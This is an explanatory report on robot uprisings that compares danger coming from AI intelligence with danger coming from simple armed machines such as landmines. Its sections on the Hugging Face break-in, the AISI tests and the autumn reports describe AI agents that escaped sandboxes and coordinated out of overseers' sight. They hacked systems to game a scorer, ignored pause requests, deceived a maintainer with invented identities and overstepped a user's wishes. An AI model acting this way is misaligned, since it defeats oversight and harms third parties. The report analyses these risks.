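# Robot Uprisings With and Without Artificial Intelligence

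## What counts as a robot, as autonomy, as intelligence and as an uprising

A robot uprising is a scenario in which many machines act together against the people who should control them, and carry on when those people try to stop them. The idea began as the plot of a play and now covers several different worries: that an artificial intelligence (AI) will pursue goals nobody gave it, that armies will field weapons that pick their own targets, that machines will copy themselves faster than anyone can destroy them, or that a criminal or a government will take over someone else's fleet of robots. Some of these worries presuppose AI, but others may not, and it is an open question how much of the danger would remain if the machines were strong, fast and numerous but not intelligent.

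People use "robotic", "autonomous" and "intelligent" almost as synonyms, but many machines are only one of the three, so the terms need more careful definitions than they get in everyday speech.

### Where the word and the plot come from

The Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* in 1920, and a theatre in Hradec Králové first staged it in January 1921. The play gave English the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. In the play, a factory on an island makes robots from an artificial living substance, not metal, and sells them as cheap workers. By the end, the robots have killed every human but one.

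The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* are skilled workers years before the general uprising, so skill is not what sets it off. In the first scene, one of them types the factory's letters, and Domin, the general manager, is proud of having left out everything that work doesn't require. He says that a working machine "must not play the piano, must not feel happy". After the uprising begins, Dr Gall, the factory's physiologist, admits that he altered some robots to make their temperament more human. Helena, Domin's wife, admits that she talked him into it because she wanted them to have souls. Gall thinks these changes explain the revolt. Busman, who runs the business side, doubts it because only a few hundred of the millions of robots were altered. He thinks a revolt was bound to happen once the factory had made so many robots that they were stronger than mankind.

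The play offers two competing explanations for the uprising, that the machines' desires changed and that they were simply too strong. Neither involves the machines becoming more intelligent. Researchers usually date AI as a field from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, thirty-five years after the play's premiere.

### Robot, capability, autonomy, intelligence

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a robot in *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". ("Actuated" means moved by motors, hydraulics or the like.) The definition does not mention intelligence, and the draft fourth edition (2025) keeps the same wording. In this report, "robot" means much the same thing: a programmed machine that senses, and that moves or acts in the physical world, with some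 degree of autonomy.

ISO classes a manipulator that a person steers at a distance as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. A drone that a pilot flies by hand from take-off to impact would presumably also be excluded, although most drones now steady and navigate themselves at least partly. This report still covers such machines because one of the main worries is about the people who control them.

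*Capability* is what a machine can physically do: its force, speed, reach, weapons and endurance. A dockside crane has a great deal of it.

ISO defines *autonomy* as the ability to perform intended tasks without human intervention, based on the machine's current state and what it senses. It suggests grading autonomy by both the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from people. Combining the two is sensible for most engineering, but this report has to separate them because a machine can be wholly independent of people and decide very badly. The word "intended" is also awkward, since a robot in revolt is by assumption doing something its makers did not intend. This report therefore uses autonomy to mean independence alone, measured by how long, and over how many choices, a machine acts without a person deciding.

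The quality of the decisions belongs under *intelligence*. The definition that AI researchers cite perhaps most often comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever it deals with, from a coin-tossing game to a city. They also turn the sentence into a formula:

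$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, where reward represents success at the goal. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves that environment's weight in the sum. The sum includes every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. Legg and Hutter say the main drawback of their definition is that K is not computable, so no one can calculate the score exactly, but it is still good for comparisons.

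Legg and Hutter apply their measure to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its V is very high at chess, but chess is only one of infinitely many environments and has a small weight, and Deep Blue's V is close to zero in the rest. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and nine times out of ten repeats whatever worked best. They say that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

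*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still treats Legg and Hutter's definition as one candidate among several. Legg and Hutter themselves quote a statement, signed by 52 experts, that lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience. Their own definition suits this report better for two reasons. It treats intelligence as the effect of whatever abilities an agent has, so nobody needs to decide whether a machine "really" reasons. It also represents sensors and limbs only as channels for signals, which keeps intelligence separate from capability. This report defines intelligence as how well a system reaches goals across varied and unfamiliar situations, *including against resistance*. The last phrase is there for emphasis, since those situations may include people actively trying to stop the system.

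A system can score very low and still perform superbly at one task, and a catastrophe requires success in only one environment, the actual world on a particular day. Low intelligence therefore does not by itself limit how much harm a system can do.

Five familiar machines show how far the properties come apart. The placings are rough, and individual products would shift them.

| Machine | Capability | Autonomy | Intelligence |
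|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Great force and speed, within a few metres of one spot | Long, over very few choices: it repeats a programmed cycle | Close to none |
| Landmine | Lethal, at one spot | Years, over a single choice | None |
| Remote-controlled drone | Travels far, can carry a weapon | Low: the pilot decides | None of its own; the pilot supplies it |
| Chess program | None | Picks every move of a game unaided | Superb at chess, very low in general |
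| General-purpose AI agent (software that takes a goal and works towards it with a computer's tools) | None directly; it acts through people and connected machines | Many choices over a long task | The highest of the five |

Of the machines in the table, the landmine works longest without human attention, but it has no intelligence and, because it has no program, is not a robot. The AI agent has the most intelligence but cannot move physical objects. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar contrast between classical robots, many of which have bodies but little autonomy or reasoning, and agentic AI, which can reason but mostly lacks a body. Perlo and colleagues use "embodied AI" for the overlap, where large trained models turn camera images and instructions into movement. They concede that the term is partly a marketing device to distinguish recent work from traditional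 robotics. Their picture has only two circles and puts autonomy and reasoning in the same one, as ISO's grading does, so it has no place for a landmine, which works unattended but cannot reason.

### Where "AI" begins

If the question is what machines could do without AI, something has to count as the absence of AI, and people disagree about what.

A thermostat reads a temperature, compares it with a set number and switches a boiler on or off. It does this for years unattended, but hardly anybody calls it AI. Almost everybody uses the term for a trained model such as an image classifier, whose rules were derived from examples by a training procedure. Programs made of rules that people wrote by hand are harder to classify. One with three rules looks like a thermostat, but one with ten thousand, taken down from specialist doctors and chained together to reach a diagnosis, is an "expert system",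 a type of program that was for many years among the best-known products of AI research.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, offers one official definition. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, "that can influence physical or virtual environments". Adaptation is optional, so the definition depends mainly on inference. Under Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The same recital lists "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that work from encoded knowledge as a form of inference, so an expert system seems to fit both descriptions.

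The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) try to settle such cases by example. Spam filters that learn from labelled emails count as AI, as do early expert systems for medical diagnosis. The guidelines exclude spreadsheets, database queries and any system that does all its tasks under full manual control, since such a system lacks the minimum autonomy required. They also exclude a system that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, so a simple thermostat would probably not qualify either. More surprisingly, they exclude a chess program that searches ahead through possible moves and scores the positions by hand-made rules of thumb. This description roughly fits Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter gave as a typical example of a specialised AI system.

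The Commission excludes even some machine learning from its definition of AI. For example, it excludes a model that predicts traffic on a satellite link to allocate bandwidth, because the model performs about as well as an established method for the same task. The Commission's examples are not always consistent: it counts expert systems for diagnosis as AI, but later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" as a contrast.

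Critics noticed the problem as soon as the first version of the guidelines came out in February 2025. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic in which examples were included and which were excluded, and said that the guidelines had magnified the recital's contradiction over human-written rules. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties also criticised them in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The Commission does not claim to have drawn a sharp line. It calls the guidelines non-binding, leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice, and says that no exhaustive list is possible.

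The Act's definition leaves out a good deal that matters to the question of dangerous machines, though it may suit a regulator deciding who must file paperwork. It excludes fixed-rule machines, however heavily armed, and machines that a person steers throughout. It also takes no account of capability, so an email filter and a forty-tonne self-driving lorry both qualify if they infer. It treats inference as either present or absent and does not grade intelligence.

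This report distinguishes rules that people write from behaviour that a system derives from data or works out for itself. It counts hand-written rule systems, including expert systems, as fixed rules, although the Commission would call some of them AI. Once training ends, a model is also a fixed list of arithmetic operations, which a person could write out as rules. To exclude such models, "fixed rules" here means only rules that people have written, or could write with known methods, without first training a model to find them.

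### What makes it an uprising

An event counts as a robot uprising when many machines take coordinated action against the people who should control them and persist when those people resist. The machines need not hate anyone or know what they are doing, because the definition covers only behaviour.

Coordination is the easiest of the conditions to meet. In ISO's vocabulary, "robot cooperation" means that several robots exchange information and actions so that their movements work together on a task, and hand-written rules can achieve this. Getting a machine to act against its controllers is not hard either. A machine that follows its rules exactly will do so as soon as its controllers change their minds, if the rules don't allow for that.

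Persistence is the difficult term, and it covers two different things. A machine may persist because it is hard to stop, for example because there are many copies of it, it has thick armour, or nobody built an off switch. Or it may persist because it responds, moving when people find it and trying something else when its first attempt fails. Responding well to opponents who keep changing their methods is close to what Legg and Hutter mean by intelligence, while being hard to stop requires no intelligence. An uprising without AI, if one is possible, would therefore have to rely largely on machines that are hard to stop.

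Three other kinds of event look similar from a distance.

A *malfunction* is a machine's failure to do its job, and it can involve many machines at once. Perlo and colleagues imagine a swarm of robots caught in a physical jam that runs people over while trying to free itself. If an operator could end this by cutting the power, it would not be an uprising, because the robots do nothing to keep the power on.

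*Hijacking* means that a person or program takes control of machines that belong to someone else. A hijacked fleet may look the same to its owner as a rebellious one, because in both cases the machines act together against him and continue when he resists. But hijacked machines are obeying the hijacker, so the remedy is to find the hijacker or shut him out. The distinction is less clear if the hijacker is an AI system that no person controls, because that system would be both hijacking the robots and defying its own developers.

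In *ordinary use as a weapon*, the people in control want the harm and use the machines to cause it. However many people die, the machines have not turned on their controllers, and the victims' complaint is against whoever gave the order.

### The replacement test

None of these categories measures how bad an event would be, and most robot accidents and most robot weapons fall far short of what the word "uprising" suggests. *Catastrophe* here means harm on the scale of millions of deaths or severe disruption of the global order. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) adopts this threshold from earlier work and gives "several million fatalities" as an example. The threshold is well below extinction, and Chin treats existential risk, a threat to humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risk. Disruption of the global order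 has no numerical threshold, so reasonable people could disagree over whether a long continental blackout qualifies.

Chin also sets out each risk as a chain that leads from a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, through an event to its consequences. Since the paper is about AI risks, several of its chains start from an AI model. The test used in the rest of this account asks what happens to a chain when the AI comes out: *replace every AI component with fixed rules or human operators, and ask whether the route still reaches catastrophe.*

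A route to catastrophe is an *AI-independent pathway* if it still works without AI. It is also an *AI-amplified pathway* if AI would make the catastrophe likelier, larger or easier to bring about. If the route does not work without AI, it is an *AI-dependent pathway*. In Chin's example of biological weapons, the hazard is a model with relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass death. A team of trained biologists could take the model's place, but the process would be slower and fewer groups could manage it, so the pathway is AI-amplified.

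The test gives wrong answers in both directions if applied carelessly. AI can be used early in a chain of events and be absent by the end. For example, engineers might use a trained model to design a machine that then runs on a few hundred lines of hand-written code, and someone who inspected only the finished machine would find no AI in it. The replacement therefore has to cover both the "building" and "use" phases that the Commission's guidelines distinguish.

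The substitute must also be one that people could supply in practice. Human pilots can easily replace the software of ten drones. For ten million drones, somebody would have to recruit, train and pay the pilots and rely on them not to refuse, so such a route may be possible in theory but impractical.

Whether an attack requires AI also depends on the threshold of harm. Suppose an attack would kill five thousand people with human operators and five million with AI. It can kill without AI but needs AI to become a catastrophe, so it belongs among the AI-dependent pathways. Much of the disagreement about robot uprisings concerns cases like this one, where everyone agrees that machines without AI can kill but not on how far the killing could grow before people stopped it.

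## The view that intelligence is the danger and robots are incidental

Many people who fear a catastrophe from AI think robots have little to do with it. They hold that a system good enough at reaching its goals will find some way to act on the world, and that a robot body is only one of several. In effect, they reverse the replacement test by removing the robots, keeping the intelligence, and concluding that most of the danger remains.

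### Consciousness, evil and robots

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, sets out this view in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. It starts with newspaper articles in which Stephen Hawking warns about the rise of robots, illustrated with an evil-looking machine carrying a weapon. According to the institute, these articles describe the scenario that AI researchers *don't* worry about. They combine as many as three misconceptions, about consciousness, evil and robots. Each is wrong for a different reason, so a reader can give up one and still be misled by the others.

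The institute argues that it makes no difference to someone hit by a driverless car whether the car has any experience of driving. Whether machines can feel is an interesting question, but people are affected by what an AI does, whatever it feels. This seems right, although consciousness could matter indirectly if it changed how a machine behaved. Even then, people would still need to watch for the behaviour.

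The institute argues that a machine can be dangerous without being malevolent: "The real worry isn't malevolence, but competence." A superintelligent AI, one far more intelligent than people, is by definition very good at attaining its goals, so it matters greatly whether those goals fit with human ones. Similarly, people who build a hydroelectric dam will destroy an anthill on the site without hating the ants, intending to harm them, or even thinking much about them.

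The institute argues that machines plainly have goals "in the narrow sense of exhibiting goal-oriented behavior", and gives the example of a heat-seeking missile. When the target turns, the missile turns too, and the simplest explanation is that it has the goal of hitting the target. The missile doesn't need to feel any purpose to have a goal in this sense, or to be dangerous. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also judges a system by its behaviour.

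The institute says that a misaligned superhuman intelligence would need "no robotic body, merely an internet connection". Through that connection it might outsmart financial markets, out-invent human researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand. Even if nobody could ever build a robot, the institute argues, a very intelligent and very rich AI could still pay or manipulate large numbers of people to do its work without their knowing what the work was for. The argument rests on a general claim that intelligence brings control. Humans control tigers because humans are smarter, although tigers are stronger, so if people stop being the smartest things on the planet, they may lose control.

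The tiger comparison proves less than it seems to. Humans did use their intelligence to gain control over tigers, but they also needed hands, and many generations, to develop fences and rifles. A clever person alone in a cage with a tiger could not control it. Intelligence needs a source of physical power, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that an AI could get that power from people and existing machines.

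### How software could act on the physical world

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everybody, try to explain this step. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the book's website, they say an AI that can talk to users or reach the internet is not really confined to its owner's servers. It could get help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or simply asking. They point out that some crime bosses have run their empires from prison.

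Their evidence that people would go along with this comes from systems that had no goal of recruiting anyone. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot model that often flattered its users, so many users demanded it back that some of the company's researchers were surprised. In another case, text from a language model brought hundreds of people out for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. These examples show that software can cheaply get people to act in the physical world. But bringing a crowd onto a street for one evening is easier than keeping people at work for months on something they would oppose if they understood it. The crime boss in prison also has advantages that a new AI would lack, such as a reputation and loyal deputies who know that informers are punished.

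Computer access is a more straightforward route. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI that can use the internet directly can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker could do from a desk. That includes much of the work of running banks, factories and utilities, because people already do it on computers.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that software holds today's robots back more than hardware does, and that a sufficiently smart AI could take robots over by hacking them or by persuading whoever is in charge of them. It might not have to, since AI companies could well put their systems in control of robot fleets. The longer it takes for AI to become that smart, the more robots there will be to take over. Even so, they think a superintelligent AI might manage with no robots and only a couple of human helpers in the right laboratory. Robots are incidental on this account because other things could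 take their place, though they could still play a part. This claim leaves aside the question of who would keep the power stations and data centres running if the people were gone.

### What it would mean to lose control

The Future of Life Institute warns that people might cede control, but it does not say what that would consist of. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, is more exact. By an AI takeover he means that AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. He sets aside cases in which some people use AI to seize power over others, and cases in which the world becomes too complicated for anyone to steer. He describes three ways in which people could end up disempowered:

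- *Domination* is illegitimate power over people, where power over someone means being able to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Not all such power is illegitimate. A good basketball coach has it over a team that has agreed to the arrangement and benefits from it.
- *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's ability to build decent lives, for instance to get food and shelter or form relationships.
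- *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A human dictatorship would not count, because a human would still be deciding.

None of these requires a robot or a battle. Disenfranchisement could in principle happen without many deaths, but if it were complete it would presumably still be a catastrophe, because it would severely disrupt the global order. It might not be an uprising, though, since if people never noticed or never objected, there would be no resistance for the machines to persist against.

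Bales also finds a gap in the usual argument, which treats power *to* do things as if it were power *over* others. People who expect a takeover often reason that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal, so AI systems with all sorts of goals will tend to seek them. These resources give power to do things, which machines can gain without people losing any. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, for example, and the patients are better off too. Only power over others has to come at somebody's expense.

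Bales thinks the argument can be repaired if AI systems would have reasons to want power over people as well. They might want human labour, or want to stop people from switching them off or building a rival. How bad this would be depends heavily on the scope of their goals. He compares a trading system whose goal is to advise on one particular trade within the next minute with a system whose goal is to make ever more money, with no limit on when or how. The first has little reason to care who runs the world, while the second might treat even slight human interference as a hindrance. Bales leaves open whether AI systems will come to have such broad goals.

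Bales raises two further doubts about the repaired argument. First, a weak AI could not gain power over people, while an extremely strong one might not need their labour or be threatened by their anger, so the argument works best for systems in between. Second, force isn't always the best way to get something from others. Countries often trade when they could fight, because war is expensive and the aggressor may lose. For most of the paper, Bales assumes that AI systems will gain a lot of power, to ask what would follow, but he guesses that they won't seek it insatiably. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is still speculative.

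### The trouble with the missile

The heat-seeking missile is a difficult case for the view that intelligence is what makes machines dangerous. It can kill and has a goal in the narrow sense, but it has almost no intelligence. If goals are what make a machine dangerous, then many machines without AI are dangerous, and the danger does not seem to depend on AI.

The reply is that the institute uses the missile only to show that machines can have goals. The danger it describes also requires competence at reaching a goal across many situations, including ones the designers never thought of. A missile that follows heat will follow a hot enough decoy. After missing, it doesn't work out what fooled it, look for the pilot's airfield or gather resources for another attempt. Its goal is also very narrow in Bales's sense, since it concerns one target and lasts a minute or so at most. An intelligent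 system with the same target could learn from each failure and try another approach, which makes it hard to defend against.

The reply explains why intelligence is dangerous, but it doesn't show that machines without it are safe. A decoy only helps someone who has one ready, and a large number of such missiles could do a lot of damage before anyone found the right countermeasure.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

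The institute's claim about an internet connection concerned a hypothetical superhuman system. In July 2026, agents well short of that level partly tested the claim. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no internet access or contact with the others. The agents also ran under weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

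According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents bypassed both restrictions. They found flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages, left one another messages on it, and used it to reach the internet. The earliest message dates from a training run in May. Heavy agent activity later knocked the server out, and engineers rebuilt it in early July. The rebuild erased the messages, but by 8 July the agents had another message board. From there some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

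METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated the agents' behaviour separately. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack. Each agent was one run of a model with its own sandbox, and most were runs of the same unreleased research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

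The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had publicly identified the culprit, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models. OpenAI adds that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face later said that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests.

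The agents were trying to cheat on a test, a motive that closely fits the institute's point about competence and malice. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. By Greenblatt's account, the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Most of the agents already had the right answer by a shortcut, but had read that the scorer would also check how they found it. They never established whether they needed to break in. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so getting into another company's servers could not have improved their scores.

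They also did not behave as a single mind. They divided up the work and offered one another help, but they got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause. A few refused to take part, and one of them called what the others were doing "clearly unethical". Another agent stopped because it had no authorisation, then carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

The incident was a serious loss of control, and OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", but it is hard to call it a rebellion. It did meet some of the conditions for an uprising, since many agents acted together against the restrictions their developers had set, and they restored their message board after it disappeared. However, the people in charge of the July clean-up did not know that the board existed, so the agents were not overcoming a determined effort to stop them. OpenAI began to shut the runs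 down on 19 July, and its account mentions no attempt by the agents to prevent this. The agents were also pursuing a goal that OpenAI had given them, which was to pass the test.

Human hackers could also have carried out an intrusion like this one, so by the replacement test the harm to Hugging Face did not depend on AI, although AI amplified it. The company says such tools make a long, many-sided attack cheaper to run. AI was necessary, however, for 700 attackers to set to work without any person telling them to.

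### The British tests

Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations outside the exercise, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. However, one agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort.

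That agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files and messages to real people. Another agent left notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and some of them later found and used the accounts left for them. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. It has found no resulting real-world harm.

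These runs are evidence about persuasion, whereas the Hugging Face case is mostly about computer access. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It turned to deception because the task was difficult, and in some runs because a faulty prompt had led it to believe there was no permitted solution, although AISI saw the same behaviour in runs with correct instructions. The persuasion failed because an ordinary volunteer was cautious, but AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases.

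AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agent did not have to break out. AISI is also unsure how far the agent understood that the people were real. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it tested the model on ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product. The summer's incidents are therefore evidence that an agent without a body can act on other people's systems, and on the people themselves, without anyone asking it to, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.

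The two incidents don't come close to demonstrating a route to catastrophe. The agents used two of the channels that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, with some success at computer access and none at persuasion. To kill on a large scale, an AI would have to turn such access into physical effects and keep going while governments tried to stop it, and neither incident tested whether an AI could do that.

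### Reports from the autumn

More cases were reported in the following months, most on weaker evidence. Reuters reported in September that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Volunteers then found more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

In October about 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a mathematics benchmark. A company called Trajectory Labs had asked them for the official answers to problems that did not exist, and had repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian account based on what the two organisations published, says the agents posed as staff and sent more than 36,000 requests in three hours to a decoy that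 Epoch had set up. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution and found the real server again. Trajectory Labs says it used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. Of all the cases, this one comes nearest to machines adapting as people try to stop them, but the agents were following an instruction to persist.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of those cases public. IBTimes UK notes that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the claims. The complaint also describes a training run in September in which an agent got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nobody stepped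 in for another two hours. If that is accurate, the delay came from the company's procedures rather than from anything the agent did.

Evidence from ordinary use is more limited, and the harms are smaller. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed more than 183,000 publicly posted conversations with AI systems. It found 698 incidents in which a system had acted against its user's intentions or concealed what it had done, as ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* reports. The total levelled off in later data, but the more severe incidents rose from 1.9 to 14.1 a month. People are more likely to post a conversation when something odd has happened in it, so these figures can't give the rate for all users. In one case ITWeb describes, a software developer in Melbourne who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his agent whether it could move him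 up. The agent cancelled another customer's booking while testing what the booking system would let it do, and couldn't restore it when he asked.

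## The view that armed machines are dangerous without intelligence

Some people think that simple machines like the heat-seeking missile are a more pressing danger than intelligent ones. They hold that harm comes from giving a machine force and leaving it to act, however simple it is. Most of them write about war, industrial accidents or the law of armed conflict, and seldom mention uprisings. They worry about a machine that follows its rules when no one can stop it.

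### Machines that outrun correction

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave an early version of the argument. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the assumption that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. Wiener argued that machines act much faster and more precisely than people over a limited range of operations, so they can outdo people at a task even when they "do not in any way transcend man's intelligence". People may not understand what a machine is doing until it has finished, when it is too late for criticism to help. Similarly, a car may hit a wall before its driver can react to what he sees.

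Wiener adds that being able to stop a machine is of little use without the information to know when to stop it. He compares this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient has healthy muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. In another of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output. The factory is neither intelligent nor especially fast, but it makes so many bottles nobody will buy that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

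A rough product captures the argument:

$$H \approx N \times r \times T$$

H is the total harm, N is the number of machines acting on the same faulty rule, r is the harm each one does per hour, and T is the number of hours people take to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the machines. Intelligence does not appear in the formula. An intelligent machine could increase any of the three terms, for instance by hiding what it was doing to lengthen T, but so could a faster gun, a larger factory order or a missing off switch.

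Wiener held this view only in part. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had predicted that machines might come to rule people, but Wiener thought the machines of Butler's day were far less hazardous than those of 1960 because they had only power, without thinking or communication. He was most concerned about programs that learn, such as one for checkers that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He thought machines that do not learn were "probably already in use" in push-button war, but the disaster he describes in such a war involves a learning machine, trained on war games, that wins under the games' scoring rules even though the country is lost.

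### A definition that includes mines

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that, once switched on, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The weapon's sensors measure something like heat, movement or weight, and it fires when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. It "may, but need not, rely on artificial intelligence". A weapon that only steers itself to a target somebody has already chosen doesn't count. The ICRC used much the same definition in a 2016 paper, which referred to autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets.

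This definition covers landmines, which the ICRC calls "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. It also covers the rapid-fire guns that defend warships against incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they detect a target. The users of these weapons do not choose who or what will set off a strike, and probably won't know exactly when or where it will happen. They therefore have to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, wherever and whenever it is active. The ICRC thinks people can do this only under strict limits on the targets, the place and the duration.

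Armed forces already keep to such limits with most of these weapons. They typically use them against objects such as missiles and warships, in places without civilians, and operators who can intervene supervise almost all of them. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC cites them when others argue that there is too little evidence of harm to justify new rules on autonomous weapons. *Autonomous weapons*, its statement to a meeting of governments, says the risks to civilians from "victim-activated weapons" are well documented.

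The ICRC says that AI worsens an existing problem, which is that the user no longer makes the decision. It says that machine learning can make a weapon's behaviour impossible for its user to predict, particularly if the weapon keeps changing after activation, and that swarms may behave in ways nobody planned.

### One sensor and one rule

A pressure mine is about as simple as an autonomous weapon can be. It has one sensor, a plate that sinks under weight, and one rule, to explode when the weight passes a threshold, often only a few kilograms. In the ICRC's terms, its target profile is anything heavy enough. The mine has no model of the world around it. It cannot distinguish a soldier from a child or detect that the war is over, and nobody can send it an order to stop.

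The International Campaign to Ban Landmines counts casualties each year in its Landmine Monitor. The latest edition recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Of these, 1,955 died, 4,930 survived with injuries, and the fate of 44 is unknown, according to the Russian outlet The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026). About 84% of those whose status is known were civilians, and half of the civilians whose ages are known were children.

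These totals include victims of shells and bombs that failed to explode when first fired or dropped, so mines alone account for fewer. Improvised mines that victims set off by stepping on them or disturbing a tripwire caused 1,530 casualties, more than any other type of device, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026).

A mine's rule never changes, but the number of victims varies considerably with what people do. The world total fell from 7,093 in 2020 to about 4,700 in 2022 before it began to climb again. In Myanmar, where both the army and the militias fighting it lay mines, casualties rose from 545 in 2022 to 2,029 in 2024 as the conflict spread, according to BNI, a Burmese news network. Syria's figure rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, mainly because more people were walking through mined fields as refugees returned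 home after the fall of the Assad government.

### Too little intelligence, and too many copies

The British roboticist Noel Sharkey thinks armed robots are dangerous largely because they are stupid. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he argued that robots could not tell a fighter from a civilian because their sensors were not good enough, nobody had defined "civilian" precisely enough to write into a program, and they lacked the battlefield awareness and common sense to deal with cases the program did not cover. He also warned that nobody could predict how two sides' robots would interact, because each side would keep its program secret from the other.

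Trained models have become much better at recognising objects and at everyday reasoning since 2012, so Sharkey's three gaps have narrowed, but a cheap weapon with a heat sensor and a fixed rule still has all of them. His argument implies that more intelligence could make some weapons safer. This is compatible with the view that intelligence is the danger, because a system can get better at recognising civilians and also better at reaching a goal that its owners would not want.

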